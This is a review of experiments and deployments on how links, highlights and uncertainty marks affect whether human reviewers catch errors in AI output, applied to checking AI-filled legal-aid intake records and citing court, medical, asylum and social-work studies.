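In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. Sixty people each checked four reports. In two of them, moving the mouse over a number showed where in the table it came from. Each faulty report had one number from the wrong field, within two units of the correct one. Participants earned a reward for each correct judgement.

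In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students whether AI answers to maths and reading questions were right. Half of the answers in the pool were correct. Some students saw coloured highlights linking facts in the question to where the answer used them, and the others saw the same answers without highlights. All had at most two minutes per answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes/no questions and the answers of an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They varied whether Theta's answers included an explanation and whether they included links to three web pages.

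The table compares each display with the same material without links or highlights. The figures for Kim and colleagues cover wrong answers without an explanation. For the medical notes, "catch rate" loosely means the share of right answers to questions about a faulty summary.

| Display | Speed | Trust | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase links (Kambhamettu and colleagues) | 1.8 minutes, against 2.9 | No clear change in confidence | 70%, against 12.5% |
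| Links to data (Torroba Hennigen and colleagues) | 20% less time | 5% more confident | No difference |
| Highlighted facts (Nguyen and colleagues) | 47 seconds, against 62 | Accepted more answers, right and wrong | 55%, against 72% |
| Web links (Kim and colleagues) | 1.4 minutes, against 0.9 | Confidence 5.4 out of 7, against 4.9 | 32%, against 22% |

Three of the four displays made people faster, but the catch rate rose in two experiments, stayed the same in one and fell in one. An office that tests new screens only by timing its reviewers could therefore choose a screen that makes them miss more errors.

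### When a link leads to more caught errors

The people who checked basketball reports knew they were looking for an inconsistency and earned money for finding it. One of them said, "I could still compare the data without annotations it just took longer". The links saved time on a comparison they would have made anyway. The readers of medical notes had a question to answer and a readable summary, so without links many of them probably took the answer from the summary. A busy intake reviewer may be more like these readers, in which case links would help more than the basketball result suggests.

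The basketball errors most closely resemble the tenant's rent of $1,050, which was also a real number from the wrong place. The link presumably led to the wrong field, and a careful person could have noticed that the field didn't fit the sentence. The lack of any gain from links there is discouraging, but each display had only about 60 faulty reports, so an improvement of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

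The large gain with medical notes also probably overstates how much links would help in legal intake. Each question directed readers to the error in the summary, whereas an intake reviewer has to work out which field to doubt. A typical note had about 300 words, while a twenty-minute interview might have 3,000. The percentages represent 28 correct answers out of 40 with links and 5 out of 40 without. The statistical test treats these 80 answers as independent, although the same 20 people gave them, but a difference of 23 correct answers is still too large to attribute to chance. When the summaries were accurate, readers answered 90% of questions correctly with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

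A full check was slow even with links. Before the experiment, Kambhamettu and colleagues paid two physicians to check summaries and links against the notes and propose corrections. The physicians typically needed 10 to 25 minutes for a summary of about 150 words. Of the 159 links they reviewed, 12 were wrong and 18 connected phrases with slightly different meanings.

### Highlights that made people accept wrong answers

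In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, students accepted 84% of right answers with highlights and 79% without, so they wrongly rejected about 16% and 21%. They caught 55% of wrong answers with highlights and 72% without. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 with highlights and 1.4 without, and their threshold for objecting (c) was about 0.45 with highlights and 0.11 without. The highlights therefore mainly made students less willing to object, and may also have made them slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

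This is likely because the highlights showed that the answer used facts from the question, but the mistake could be in how it used them. Similarly, highlighting "on the third" beside the notice date wouldn't support the choice of November.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI answers are usually right and estimate that highlights would improve people's overall accuracy on realistic sets of answers. If the same rates held for 100 extracted values, 5 of them wrong, a reviewer with highlights would raise about 5.4 fewer false alarms and miss about 0.9 more errors, so her accuracy would improve. But the office would be worse off if a missed error did more than about six times the harm of a false alarm, as missing a wrong notice date surely would.

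The size of the drop is uncertain because results varied widely between students and each student saw only ten answers. The two-minute limit may also have encouraged students to use the highlights as a shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show that every highlight does harm. An office should still measure how often reviewers catch wrong values separately, because average accuracy would have hidden the problem here.

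### Sources that most people never open

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations and web links had different effects. The table shows how often participants rejected Theta's answers and gives the sensitivity and threshold calculated from the pooled rates.

| Theta's answer came with | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
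| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Web links only | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the absolute rates are of little use for intake. The differences between the rows are more useful. Explanations mostly raised the threshold, so people accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Web links left the threshold about the same and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When a wrong answer had both an explanation and links, people caught it hardly more often than when it had neither.

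People can accept a reason without looking further, so an intake screen that offers a fluent reason for each value, such as "the tenant described a notice for unpaid rent", could do more harm than one that shows only the tenant's words.

Even the web links helped less than they could have, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants rejected wrong answers 37% of the time when they opened a link and 24% of the time when they didn't. They chose whether to click, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't. A link to the exact passage should work better, because these links opened whole web pages and participants still had to find the sentence that settled the question.

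In an earlier part of the research, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher. They opened sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but being observed could explain some of the gap. An office that pilots a new screen with a manager watching may see far more checking than it will in an ordinary week.

Contradictions in the AI's own text also helped participants catch errors. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that made it less than half. Participants rejected 30% of these wrong answers, but only 17% of the ones with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the material rather than planting them, and had only three. The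 result still supports showing both of the tenant's rent figures side by side, since a reviewer who sees "$950" and "$1,050" together would ask which one the tenant owes now.

### Cheap checks in mazes

Fok and Weld use mazes as their example of a task where people can verify an AI's explanation. Mazes also allow a cleaner test of whether people check more when checking is easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose the right exit from a maze after seeing an AI's suggestion, which was wrong one time in five. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and that path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

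Among 340 participants, the drawn path reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 squares on each side) but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. People could solve the small mazes without help, so the path saved them little effort. For intake, this suggests adding links first to fields that are slow to check. The tenant's name may need no link if she spelt it out at the start of the call, but she could have mentioned her rent anywhere in the interview.

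The form of the explanation also mattered. When Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced the drawn path with written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions as often as they did with no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them square by square. A page number for a forty-page lease is similar, because it tells the reviewer where to check the value but leaves most of the checking to her.

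In another version, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted any of their three wrong suggestions, but with only 45 chances to make the mistake, the true rate could still be several per cent. The colour worked because the computer had already located the error, which an intake system can seldom do. If it could identify $1,050 as next month's rent, it could have recorded the right figure in the first place. The closest signal it can give is that a search for a quotation failed.

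People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. The bonus in the emissions experiment had no such effect, perhaps because it was much smaller.

### Marks for uncertain values

A system can mark uncertain values instead of linking every value to its source. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways to choose what to mark. Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of AI-written code. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights where the model had assigned a low probability to its own output, and one had highlights on the parts that programmers were likely to edit. To find those parts, the researchers asked other programmers to correct the same code beforehand and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

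Highlights based on likelihood of edit led people to the errors better than highlights based on model probability. Programmers left 35% of the code unchanged when it was highlighted for likelihood of edit, compared with 54% of the same code when it had no highlights. For highlights based on model probability, the figures were 74% and 77%, which is almost no effect. A model can give a variable name low probability because several other names would also be good, so many of these highlights fell on correct code. One programmer said of them, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

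The effect on the finished code is less clear. The code passed 50% of the tests with edit-based highlights, 38% without highlights and 30% with probability highlights, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Programmers took about 8.6 minutes with edit-based highlights and 9.6 minutes with probability highlights. A ten-minute limit cut many of them off, so the real time difference may be larger.

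An office could build a similar signal from its log of reviewers' corrections. If paralegals often change the household size, the system could highlight that field. This signal would be weaker than the one in the experiment, where people had already corrected the same code, because nobody has yet corrected a new client's record. The log would also contain only the errors that reviewers caught. If they never catch the system inventing a month, notice dates will look safe in the log.

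A missing source can also be a signal, and people react to it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without sources, and one called the missing links "a red flag". But the researchers had removed links from right and wrong answers alike, so a missing link didn't help participants tell which answers were wrong. In intake, a failed search for the words behind "14-day notice" is evidence that the extraction is wrong. These experiments don't show how well reviewers would use that evidence.

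Systems can also show uncertainty in words or on a colour scale. Kim and colleagues summarise several earlier studies that highlighted uncertain parts of an AI's answer or added phrases of doubt, and conclude that only some types of uncertainty information help people decide when to rely on the AI. How the system determines uncertainty probably matters more than how it displays it. "Probably 3 November" would be useful if the system added "probably" whenever the client gave only part of a date. A colour scale based on the model's own probability might show the same date in green, suggesting that it is reliable.

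### Errors that get no mark

Marks also affect how people treat unmarked text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring a model's uncertainty about each phrase, warns that readers of a partly highlighted text may assume someone has checked the rest. It adds that the uncertainty score is lowest for confident mistakes, where a model repeats the same false claim each time it answers. Reviewers would therefore see no mark on the errors that most need one.

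The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. According to MIT News, the two online experiments showed a total of 6,739 Americans true and false headlines laid out as on Facebook. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people took a missing warning to mean that a story had passed a check.

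This finding applies only partly to intake. Participants rated how accurate a headline seemed, while an intake reviewer can check a value against its source. Some extra trust in unmarked fields is also reasonable, because if the marks cover most of the errors, an unmarked field is more likely to be correct than the average field on a screen without marks. The harm comes when reviewers trust unmarked fields more than the marks justify, for example by treating a missing warning as proof that a value is correct.

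An experiment with breast X-rays is closer to the reviewer's job, because its participants were professionals who had the evidence in front of them. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, asked 20 film readers to decide which of 60 women to call back for more tests. Thirty of the women had cancer. The readers could see the output of a program meant to mark suspicious areas, but the researchers chose cases in which its output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers later judged the same X-rays without the program.

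Readers who used the program caught fewer cancers than those who didn't, and the gap was widest for cancers the program had failed to mark correctly. This is a strong reason for concern because the readers were trained to search the whole film. But Alberdi and colleagues ran the second study to clarify unexpected results from the first, and they used different readers, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The program also failed far more often than it would in ordinary use.

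For omissions, the X-rays are a better comparison than the headlines, because the reader has to find a tumour that nothing on the screen points to, just as a reviewer has to find the missing heat in the tenant's interview. If every field in the record has some kind of mark, the reviewer may feel finished once she has gone through the marks.

The programming experiment seems at first to show the same neglect of unmarked material. With edit-based highlights, programmers left 87.1% of the unhighlighted code unchanged, whereas on the screen without highlights they left 79.3% unchanged. But the 79.3% covers all the code, including the faulty parts that the other screen highlighted. A fair comparison needs the figure for the remaining code alone, which a rough calculation can supply. On the highlighted screen, programmers left 75.3% of all the code unchanged, so the highlighted share h satisfies

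35.3h + 87.1(1 − h) = 75.3, which gives h ≈ 0.23.

On the screen without highlights, programmers left 53.5% of that same share unchanged. For the rest of the code, the figure must have been about

(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) ÷ 0.77 ≈ 87%.

That is the same as on the highlighted screen, so these averages give no sign that highlights made programmers neglect the rest. The calculation is approximate because the three tasks were not evenly spread across the displays.

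One of those tasks did contain an error that the highlights missed. The edit-based display marked a single character, and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in one special case. Three of nine programmers with that display left the special case wrong, compared with two of eleven without highlights and three of ten with probability highlights. These numbers are too small to show whether the highlights helped or hurt. Programmers could also find errors without the highlights by running their code, while an intake reviewer has no similar way to test a notice date.

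### "Source found", "source not found" and no mark

The tenant's rent would get a "source found" mark because $1,050 appears in the transcript. The reviewer would then probably accept it faster, as the students did with highlighted answers. The "14-day notice" would get a "source not found" mark, which should lead her to check it. But she would also pay less attention to errors this mark doesn't cover, and the mark would flag some correct values. For example, a strict search might flag the correct "posting on the door". If that happens often, reviewers may start to ignore the mark, as the programmer did with probability highlights.

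Presenting every field the same way doesn't suggest that the rent is correct or make the income look safe by comparison, but it also doesn't help the reviewer with the notice type.

Whether warning marks help overall depends on how much less carefully the reviewer checks the unmarked fields. Suppose she catches 60% of wrong values when no fields are marked. The tenant's record has three wrong values (income, rent and notice type), so she finds 1.8 on average. A "source not found" mark on the notice type raises her catch rate for that field to 90%. If her catch rate for the other two falls to 50%, she finds 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9 errors, slightly more than without the mark. If it falls to 40%, she finds only 1.7. These percentages are invented, and the experiments with headlines and X-rays don't show how large the fall would be for an intake record.

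MIT News reports that the effect on headlines disappeared when true stories had a "Verified" tag, presumably because a story without any tag no longer looked checked. Marking every field in the same way would not flag the wrong rent. That field would be marked "source found", which means only that a program located some words, whereas "Verified" meant that a story was true.

More exact wording could reduce that risk. A label such as "words found, meaning not checked" implies less than a green tick, and showing the source sentence next to the value would let the reviewer judge it without clicking. For the notice date, the screen could show "tenant gave the day, system added the month". None of the experiments tested labels like these.

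Highlighting the transcript might help reviewers notice the missing heat complaint, which marks on the record can't reveal. In the design by Kambhamettu and colleagues, readers can hold down a key to highlight every passage of the source that the summary used. On an intake screen, "we've had no heat for weeks" would stay unhighlighted because no field had used it. Greetings and small talk would also stay unhighlighted, so a reviewer would have to read through those too. Two participants in the medical experiment noticed that the summary didn't address passages they wanted to understand, but Kambhamettu and colleagues did not measure how many omissions people found.

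An office that tries any of these marks should separately count the errors reviewers catch in marked fields, in unmarked fields and among omissions. The total could rise only because reviewers corrected more of the notice types the system had flagged, even while they missed more wrong rents in unmarked fields than before.

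## Experiments and audits with legal reviewers

Few studies have tested legal reviewers rather than crowdworkers or physicians. The most informative one comes from a court, where staff check creditors' papers against a list of legal requirements. It includes an audit of review without AI and a trial of AI-assisted review.

### Review without AI in a Los Angeles court

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County helped design the Default Assistant. Only 6% of defendants in its debt cases respond, and court staff check as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment against the others each year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that a court attorney has about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages.

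To see what this review misses, researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts. Three law students examined each case separately, taking 14 minutes on average, and their majority view became the answer key. In 4% of cases, a defect such as an expired time limit should have barred judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and in 32%, the creditor should have had to amend its papers first.

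These rates measure the errors left after review, not the share of errors that reviewers caught. If a court attorney catches a defect and the court refuses judgment, the case is not in a sample of granted judgments. But about half of the audited cases came from a sample of requests for judgment, which could have included refusals. Six of those requests had a defect that should have barred judgment, and the court refused none of them. Six cases are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely, since reviewers who caught 39% of such defects would still miss all six about 5% of the time.

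An office that audits only its approved intake records can count the errors reviewers missed but not the ones they corrected. It should keep the AI's original values so that it can count both.

The answer key is also imperfect. For the charge-off balance (the debt when the original lender wrote it off), the students' labels agreed 92% of the time. Most balances were in order, though, so even careless students would often have agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

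κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

Here κ was 0.50, which implies chance agreement of about 84%. Some of the court's apparent misses could therefore be the students' mistakes, although taking the majority of three labels reduces that risk.

### The Default Assistant trial

Worledge and colleagues then tested their Default Assistant on 66 other law students. After 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney, each student had 12 cases to review, with at most ten minutes for each. They decided whether the creditor's papers in each case satisfied each of seven requirements. A random half of the students had only the files and the checklist. The others also saw the AI's recommendations, with quotations that a program had located in the files.

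Students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, compared with about 88% for students without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also took 25.9% less time, about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Their confidence was slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

For intake, the catch rate matters more than overall accuracy. The table covers the five requirements for which each group's 204 reviews included defects. The false alarm rates and the numbers caught are calculated from the published figures.

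| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 (91%) | 31 (97%) | 24% | 13% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 (68%) | 12 (63%) | 14% | 5% |
| Request consistent with complaint | 18 | 11 (61%) | 17 (94%) | 7% | 10% |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 11 (79%) | 12 (86%) | 14% | 5% |
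| Chain of title (who has owned the debt) | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) | 11% | 6% |

Across all seven requirements, students made about 76 fewer mistakes with AI than without it. They raised 68 fewer false alarms but caught only 8 more defects. Six of those eight defects concerned one requirement, whether the creditor had asked for more than it claimed in its complaint. Students caught 75 of 89 defects with AI (84%) and 67 without it (75%), a difference that could be due to chance.

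Reducing false alarms helps a court because each one delays a valid claim. A legal aid office would gain less, since missed errors usually matter more there than false alarms.

The catch rates for single requirements are also fragile. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, is apparently an earlier version of the paper, based on 217 reviews per group instead of 204. The catch rate for the charge-off balance fell from 82% to 76% with AI in that version but rose from 79% to 86% in the later one, and each change amounts to one defect.

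The payment date most closely resembles the tenant's notice date. Students had to compare the date in the complaint with the evidence, then check whether the creditor had sued within four years. They caught over 90% of these defects even without AI, perhaps because the checklist had a question for each step. An intake form could likewise include a question about whether the tenant stated the month herself.

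The assistant saved students the most time on facts they had to search many pages to find. It cut the time by 30% to 34% for payment dates, balances and addresses, but by only 7% for proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, which is usually in one place. For the chain of title, which takes more reasoning, it cut the time by 18%. These results fit the idea that source links help most when finding the passage is the slow part of a check.

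### Training, time and a checklist

The students did much better than the court, even without AI. Those without AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects that should have barred judgment, and those with AI rejected 9 of 11. The court had rejected none of the six such cases in the audit.

Much of this gap probably comes from the conditions of the trial. The students had just completed their training, had more than twice as long per case and used an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. They also knew that researchers were testing them. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that an office should try a checklist and protected reviewing time before it credits software with an improvement.

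The students' vigilance also led those without AI to reject 18% of cases that had no such defect. With AI, the rate was 9%. Reviewers who have just learned a list of possible defects may see them where there are none, and the assistant seems to have corrected some of these errors.

### When the assistant was wrong

The catch rates in the table are for defects in the creditors' papers. Reviewers' catch rate for the AI's own mistakes matters more for intake. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these mistakes.

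The published accuracy figures allow a rough check. The AI's recommendations were wrong in about 106 of the 1,428 decisions that each group made (204 reviews of seven requirements). Students with the assistant were wrong in 91. If they corrected more than half of the AI's mistakes, at least 54, they must also have overruled at least 39 correct recommendations, because

106 − 54 + 39 = 91.

That would be a catch rate of just over 50% and a false alarm rate of about 3%. A higher catch rate would mean more wrongly overruled recommendations too. The students' checking therefore removed a net of only about 15 mistakes, and Worledge and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage over the AI alone.

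The researchers also measured over-reliance by counting how often, when the AI was wrong, a student with the assistant accepted its recommendation while a student without it judged the same requirement correctly. The numbers were small, but the pattern appeared across the requirements. As an invented example, if the AI is wrong 20 times, and unassisted students judge 15 of those cases correctly but assisted students only 12, the assistant has caused a net three additional errors.

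This is a more useful measure than the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, since some people would have made the same mistake alone. But it compares different students, so a student who accepted a wrong recommendation might have misread the papers without it, even though another student read them correctly.

### What the quotations contributed

The trial can't show whether the quotations helped, because one group had both recommendations and quotations and the other had neither. The AI was more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement, so recommendations alone might have raised their accuracy just as much. Quotations without recommendations might also have worked, by saving students the search while leaving the judgement to them.

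A trial would need at least a third group that saw recommendations without quotations to separate these effects. In an intake trial, some reviewers would see only the filled-in fields, and others would see the same fields with source passages.

The time limit could also have distorted the results. The website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a student who ran out of time would have missed defects without looking for them. The effect was probably small, since students without AI took just under six minutes per case on average.

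The students were also new to the work and used the assistant in a single four-hour session. Court staff know these files far better, but they might grow less careful after months of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

### Highlights and summaries of legal complaints

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested AI highlights separately from AI summaries. They asked 206 law students to read three legal complaints and answer detailed questions about them, such as where a company had its address for service. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlights in the complaint, and others saw both or neither. Darker highlights marked words that had more influence on the AI's summary.

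| Help from AI | Effect on time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 16 minutes, against 22 without AI | No clear difference |
| Summary | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both | Slower than highlights alone | No clear difference |

All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the questions correctly. The statistical test could rule out only gaps of about seven points or more, so highlights may have made students slightly more or less accurate.

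It is unclear why the highlights saved time. Students with highlights did no better on questions whose answers were in highlighted text, and they were as likely as the others to scroll to the end of the complaint. It is easier to explain why the summary didn't help, because a single sentence such as "Defendant wrongfully attempted to collect a debt" can't answer a question about an address. An intake record with 40 fields contains much more of the information a reviewer needs, but also more that could be wrong.

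The experiment didn't measure whether students caught AI errors. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged good enough to publish. The result supports highlighting a transcript to speed up reading, but it doesn't show what happens when the highlights explain a wrong value.

Nielsen and colleagues had first tried the task on crowdworkers, who answered very few questions correctly even when their pay depended on it. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the crowdworkers' catch rates from the emissions experiment to legal papers.

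Lawyers may prefer summaries even where highlights work better. In interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), four legal experts favoured AI summaries over a display that fades the less important words of a text. One found the faded words hard to ignore and said, "I probably would trust a generated summary more". The interviews did not test whether the summaries would lead the experts to the right answer.

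### Legal editors who checked AI summaries

Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, studied people whose job was closer to intake review. Two legal editors checked one-sentence AI summaries of complaints before publication, with highlights in the complaint to show where each summary came from. One type of highlighting shaded each word according to its influence on the summary, a method Nielsen and colleagues later used. The other marked words that appeared in both texts.

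Nielsen and colleagues report that influence-based highlights cut the average time per complaint from 148 to 83 seconds, while highlighting shared words saved no time. The editors also said that the influence-based highlights made them trust the summaries more. Highlighting shared words resembles searching the transcript for the tenant's "$1,050", so the result is weak evidence that such matches may not speed up a reviewer's work.

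The study had only two editors, so the size of the time saving is very uncertain. It also did not score the quality of their work, because they had to keep working on each summary until it was acceptable. That rule should have kept quality up, but the editors themselves decided what was acceptable. If the highlights made them overlook a mistake, it would not show up in the times or interviews. This is a real risk, because highlights lowered the catch rate in the experiment with maths and reading questions.

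### Showing the reviewer what is missing

Neither kind of highlight shows an editor which facts a summary has left out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype designed to do this for depositions, the transcripts of witnesses questioned under oath before trial. The paper's nine sample transcripts average about 3,760 lines, so a lawyer can't easily reread one to check a summary.

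The prototype first has a language model list the key facts in the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. A model then compares the summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. The lawyer sees the missing facts and can choose which to add. The screen also marks statements in the summary that their citations don't fully support.

In one example, the summary gives the value of a "life insurance policy" as $10 million. The witness confirmed the amount but never said the policy was life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. The tenant's "14-day notice" has the same fault.

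For the tenant's heating, this design would help more than marks on filled fields. If the first step had picked out "no heat for weeks", the reviewer would see it on her screen even though the record has no field for it. She could then judge it in seconds rather than search the whole interview.

But the list comes from a language model too. A model that overlooks the heating when it fills in the record may overlook it again when it lists the facts, and a screen that shows nothing missing could then give the reviewer false confidence. If the list included every detail, she would have to pick out the heating from many facts that don't matter. Farzi and colleagues hope to let users label facts as vital, which would help with long lists. They describe the design but don't test it on lawyers, so we don't know how many omissions people would catch with it.

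### Suspicion of AI and reported checking

The errors in the Default Assistant trial arose naturally, so the researchers could locate them with an answer key but couldn't choose which kinds the students would face. A trial would be more informative about intake if it gave lawyers a record with a planted digit error, an invented notice type and a missing complaint about heating. Other recent studies of lawyers and AI output measure attitudes and habits, which are a poor substitute for testing which errors lawyers catch.

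In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents acknowledging a debt and gave higher marks for correctness to those labelled as written by a human. Nobody criticised any of the documents for failing to meet the legal requirements, so the lower marks seem to reflect the label more than any fault in the text.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India about how they check AI output. Those who said they had come across invented legal citations also reported checking more often. Such encounters may make people more careful, but people who check more will also find more invented citations. The answers are self-reported, so they don't measure how many errors the students caught. The survey is therefore weak evidence that an office could raise its catch rate by showing new reviewers real mistakes from its own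 records.

### Human review of documents in litigation

Lawyers had doubts about human checking long before language models. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and lawyers traditionally read the files to find them. In *An Uncommon Task*, Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022) describe the TREC Legal Track, a research programme that tested software for this work from 2006 to 2011. Teams searched a large collection of documents for material relevant to invented lawsuits. From 2008, an experienced litigator had the final say on what counted as relevant to each request.

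In 2009, these litigators also checked decisions that law students and professional document reviewers had made. They reported "flagrant errors" and warned that human review might be less reliable than the profession believed. The remark does not show how common these errors were.

A later article used the programme's results to argue that lawyers working with software could find relevant documents more effectively than lawyers reading everything by hand. Delgado and colleagues note that courts and litigants still cite the article, but that its first author had been both a coordinator of the programme and one of its deciding litigators, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

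Reviewers sometimes disagree without either being wrong. The litigator had the final say on relevance because that lawyer would have been responsible for the case, but another lawyer might have judged it differently. When two attorneys rated AI summaries for Nielsen and colleagues, both approved 58 of 100 summaries and at least one approved 91, so they disagreed on 33. In an office with a single reviewer, whether such a summary passed would depend on which attorney reviewed it.

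### Why recall is easier to estimate for documents than for interviews

To calculate recall, the share of relevant items that a review finds, researchers need to know how many relevant items there were, including the ones everybody missed. The TREC organisers estimated that number by also sampling documents that every team had classified as irrelevant.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that lawyers go through 100,000 documents and correctly pick out 1,800 relevant ones. They discard 98,000. A senior lawyer then reads a random 1,000 of the discarded documents and finds 5 that were relevant. That suggests about 490 missed documents in the whole discard pile, so

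recall ≈ 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 490) ≈ 79%.

The estimate is rough because finding 5 in 1,000 is compatible with a recall of about 61% to 92%. A larger sample would narrow the range. The method works because the collection is closed and consists of separate documents, each of which had a chance of entering the sample.

The Default Assistant trial also had a closed set. Every case had the same seven requirements, so a missing piece of evidence counted as a failure of one of them. The catch rate would not have included any problem outside those seven.

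The transcript of an intake interview isn't divided into separate facts that someone can sample at random. "We've had no heat for weeks, and the landlord knows" could count as one fact or three. Which facts are relevant also depends on the legal problem, and a lawyer may not recognise a repair claim until later in the case.

An office can still estimate how many relevant facts a transcript contains by having two experienced paralegals read it and list the facts separately. Suppose one lists ten facts and the other eight, with six on both lists. The second paralegal found six of the first one's ten, which suggests that she finds about 60% of the relevant facts. If her eight facts are 60% of the total, the total is about 13 (8 ÷ 0.6), one more than the twelve different facts on the two lists.

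This calculation assumes that the two paralegals overlook different things. If both tend to ignore housing conditions in eviction cases, the estimated total will be too low and the intake record will look more complete than it is. The TREC organisers sampled the documents that all teams had rejected because they feared that the teams, too, had missed the same relevant ones.

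## Records from systems in use and from court cases

Experiments usually end within a day or a few weeks. Records from systems in regular use could show whether people still find errors after months of mostly correct output. But most organisations that publish results have measured how much time they saved and haven't counted the errors people caught.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the published deployment closest to legal intake. In 2024, the interior ministry tried a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide the claims. Officials logged 334 cases with a summary and 95 without.

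Officials who had a summary reported getting through the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% saving that implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. This left them less time with the transcript in which to notice anything the summary had left out. They may have read just as carefully because they knew what to look for, but nobody measured that.

Technical specialists checked every summary before any official saw it, and removed the 9% that they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore can't show how many of those errors the officials would have caught. The 9% also leaves out any faulty summaries that the specialists missed. If they caught three quarters of the faulty summaries, 12% were faulty at the start, and about 3% of the summaries that reached officials were still faulty.

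Quality assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality, but it doesn't give the sample size. None of the 11 officials interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people can't report an influence they didn't notice.

The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for the passage. Of the 26 officials who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Nearly a quarter of users were not fully confident in the summary's content.

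In *Saving time, risking lives*, written for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Alsherif (2026) said that the Home Office would roll out the tool in January 2026. EIN, a British website on immigration law, reports a legal opinion that criticises the tool for creating new text instead of indexing what the applicant said. This distinction also matters in legal intake, because an index sends the reviewer to the interview, but a reviewer may read a fluent summary instead of the interview.

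### Social work and legal aid

British social workers use similar tools to write up their meetings with clients. According to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, as well as senior staff. Almost all the social workers saw benefits. The authorities' own evaluations focused on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care.

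The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but have very different views of their accuracy and of the "human in the loop". Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* adds that they do so despite a lack of training and guidance. Two teams could therefore both report that a person reviews every note, even if one compares it with the recording and the other skims it. Interviews can reveal such differences, but not how many errors each team misses.

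Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 British councils use one such tool, Magic Notes. In an evaluation commissioned by its maker, Beam, staff said the tool saved time but they had to correct inaccuracies and assumptions, which sometimes took a while. Reviewers therefore catch some errors, but there is no figure for how many they miss.

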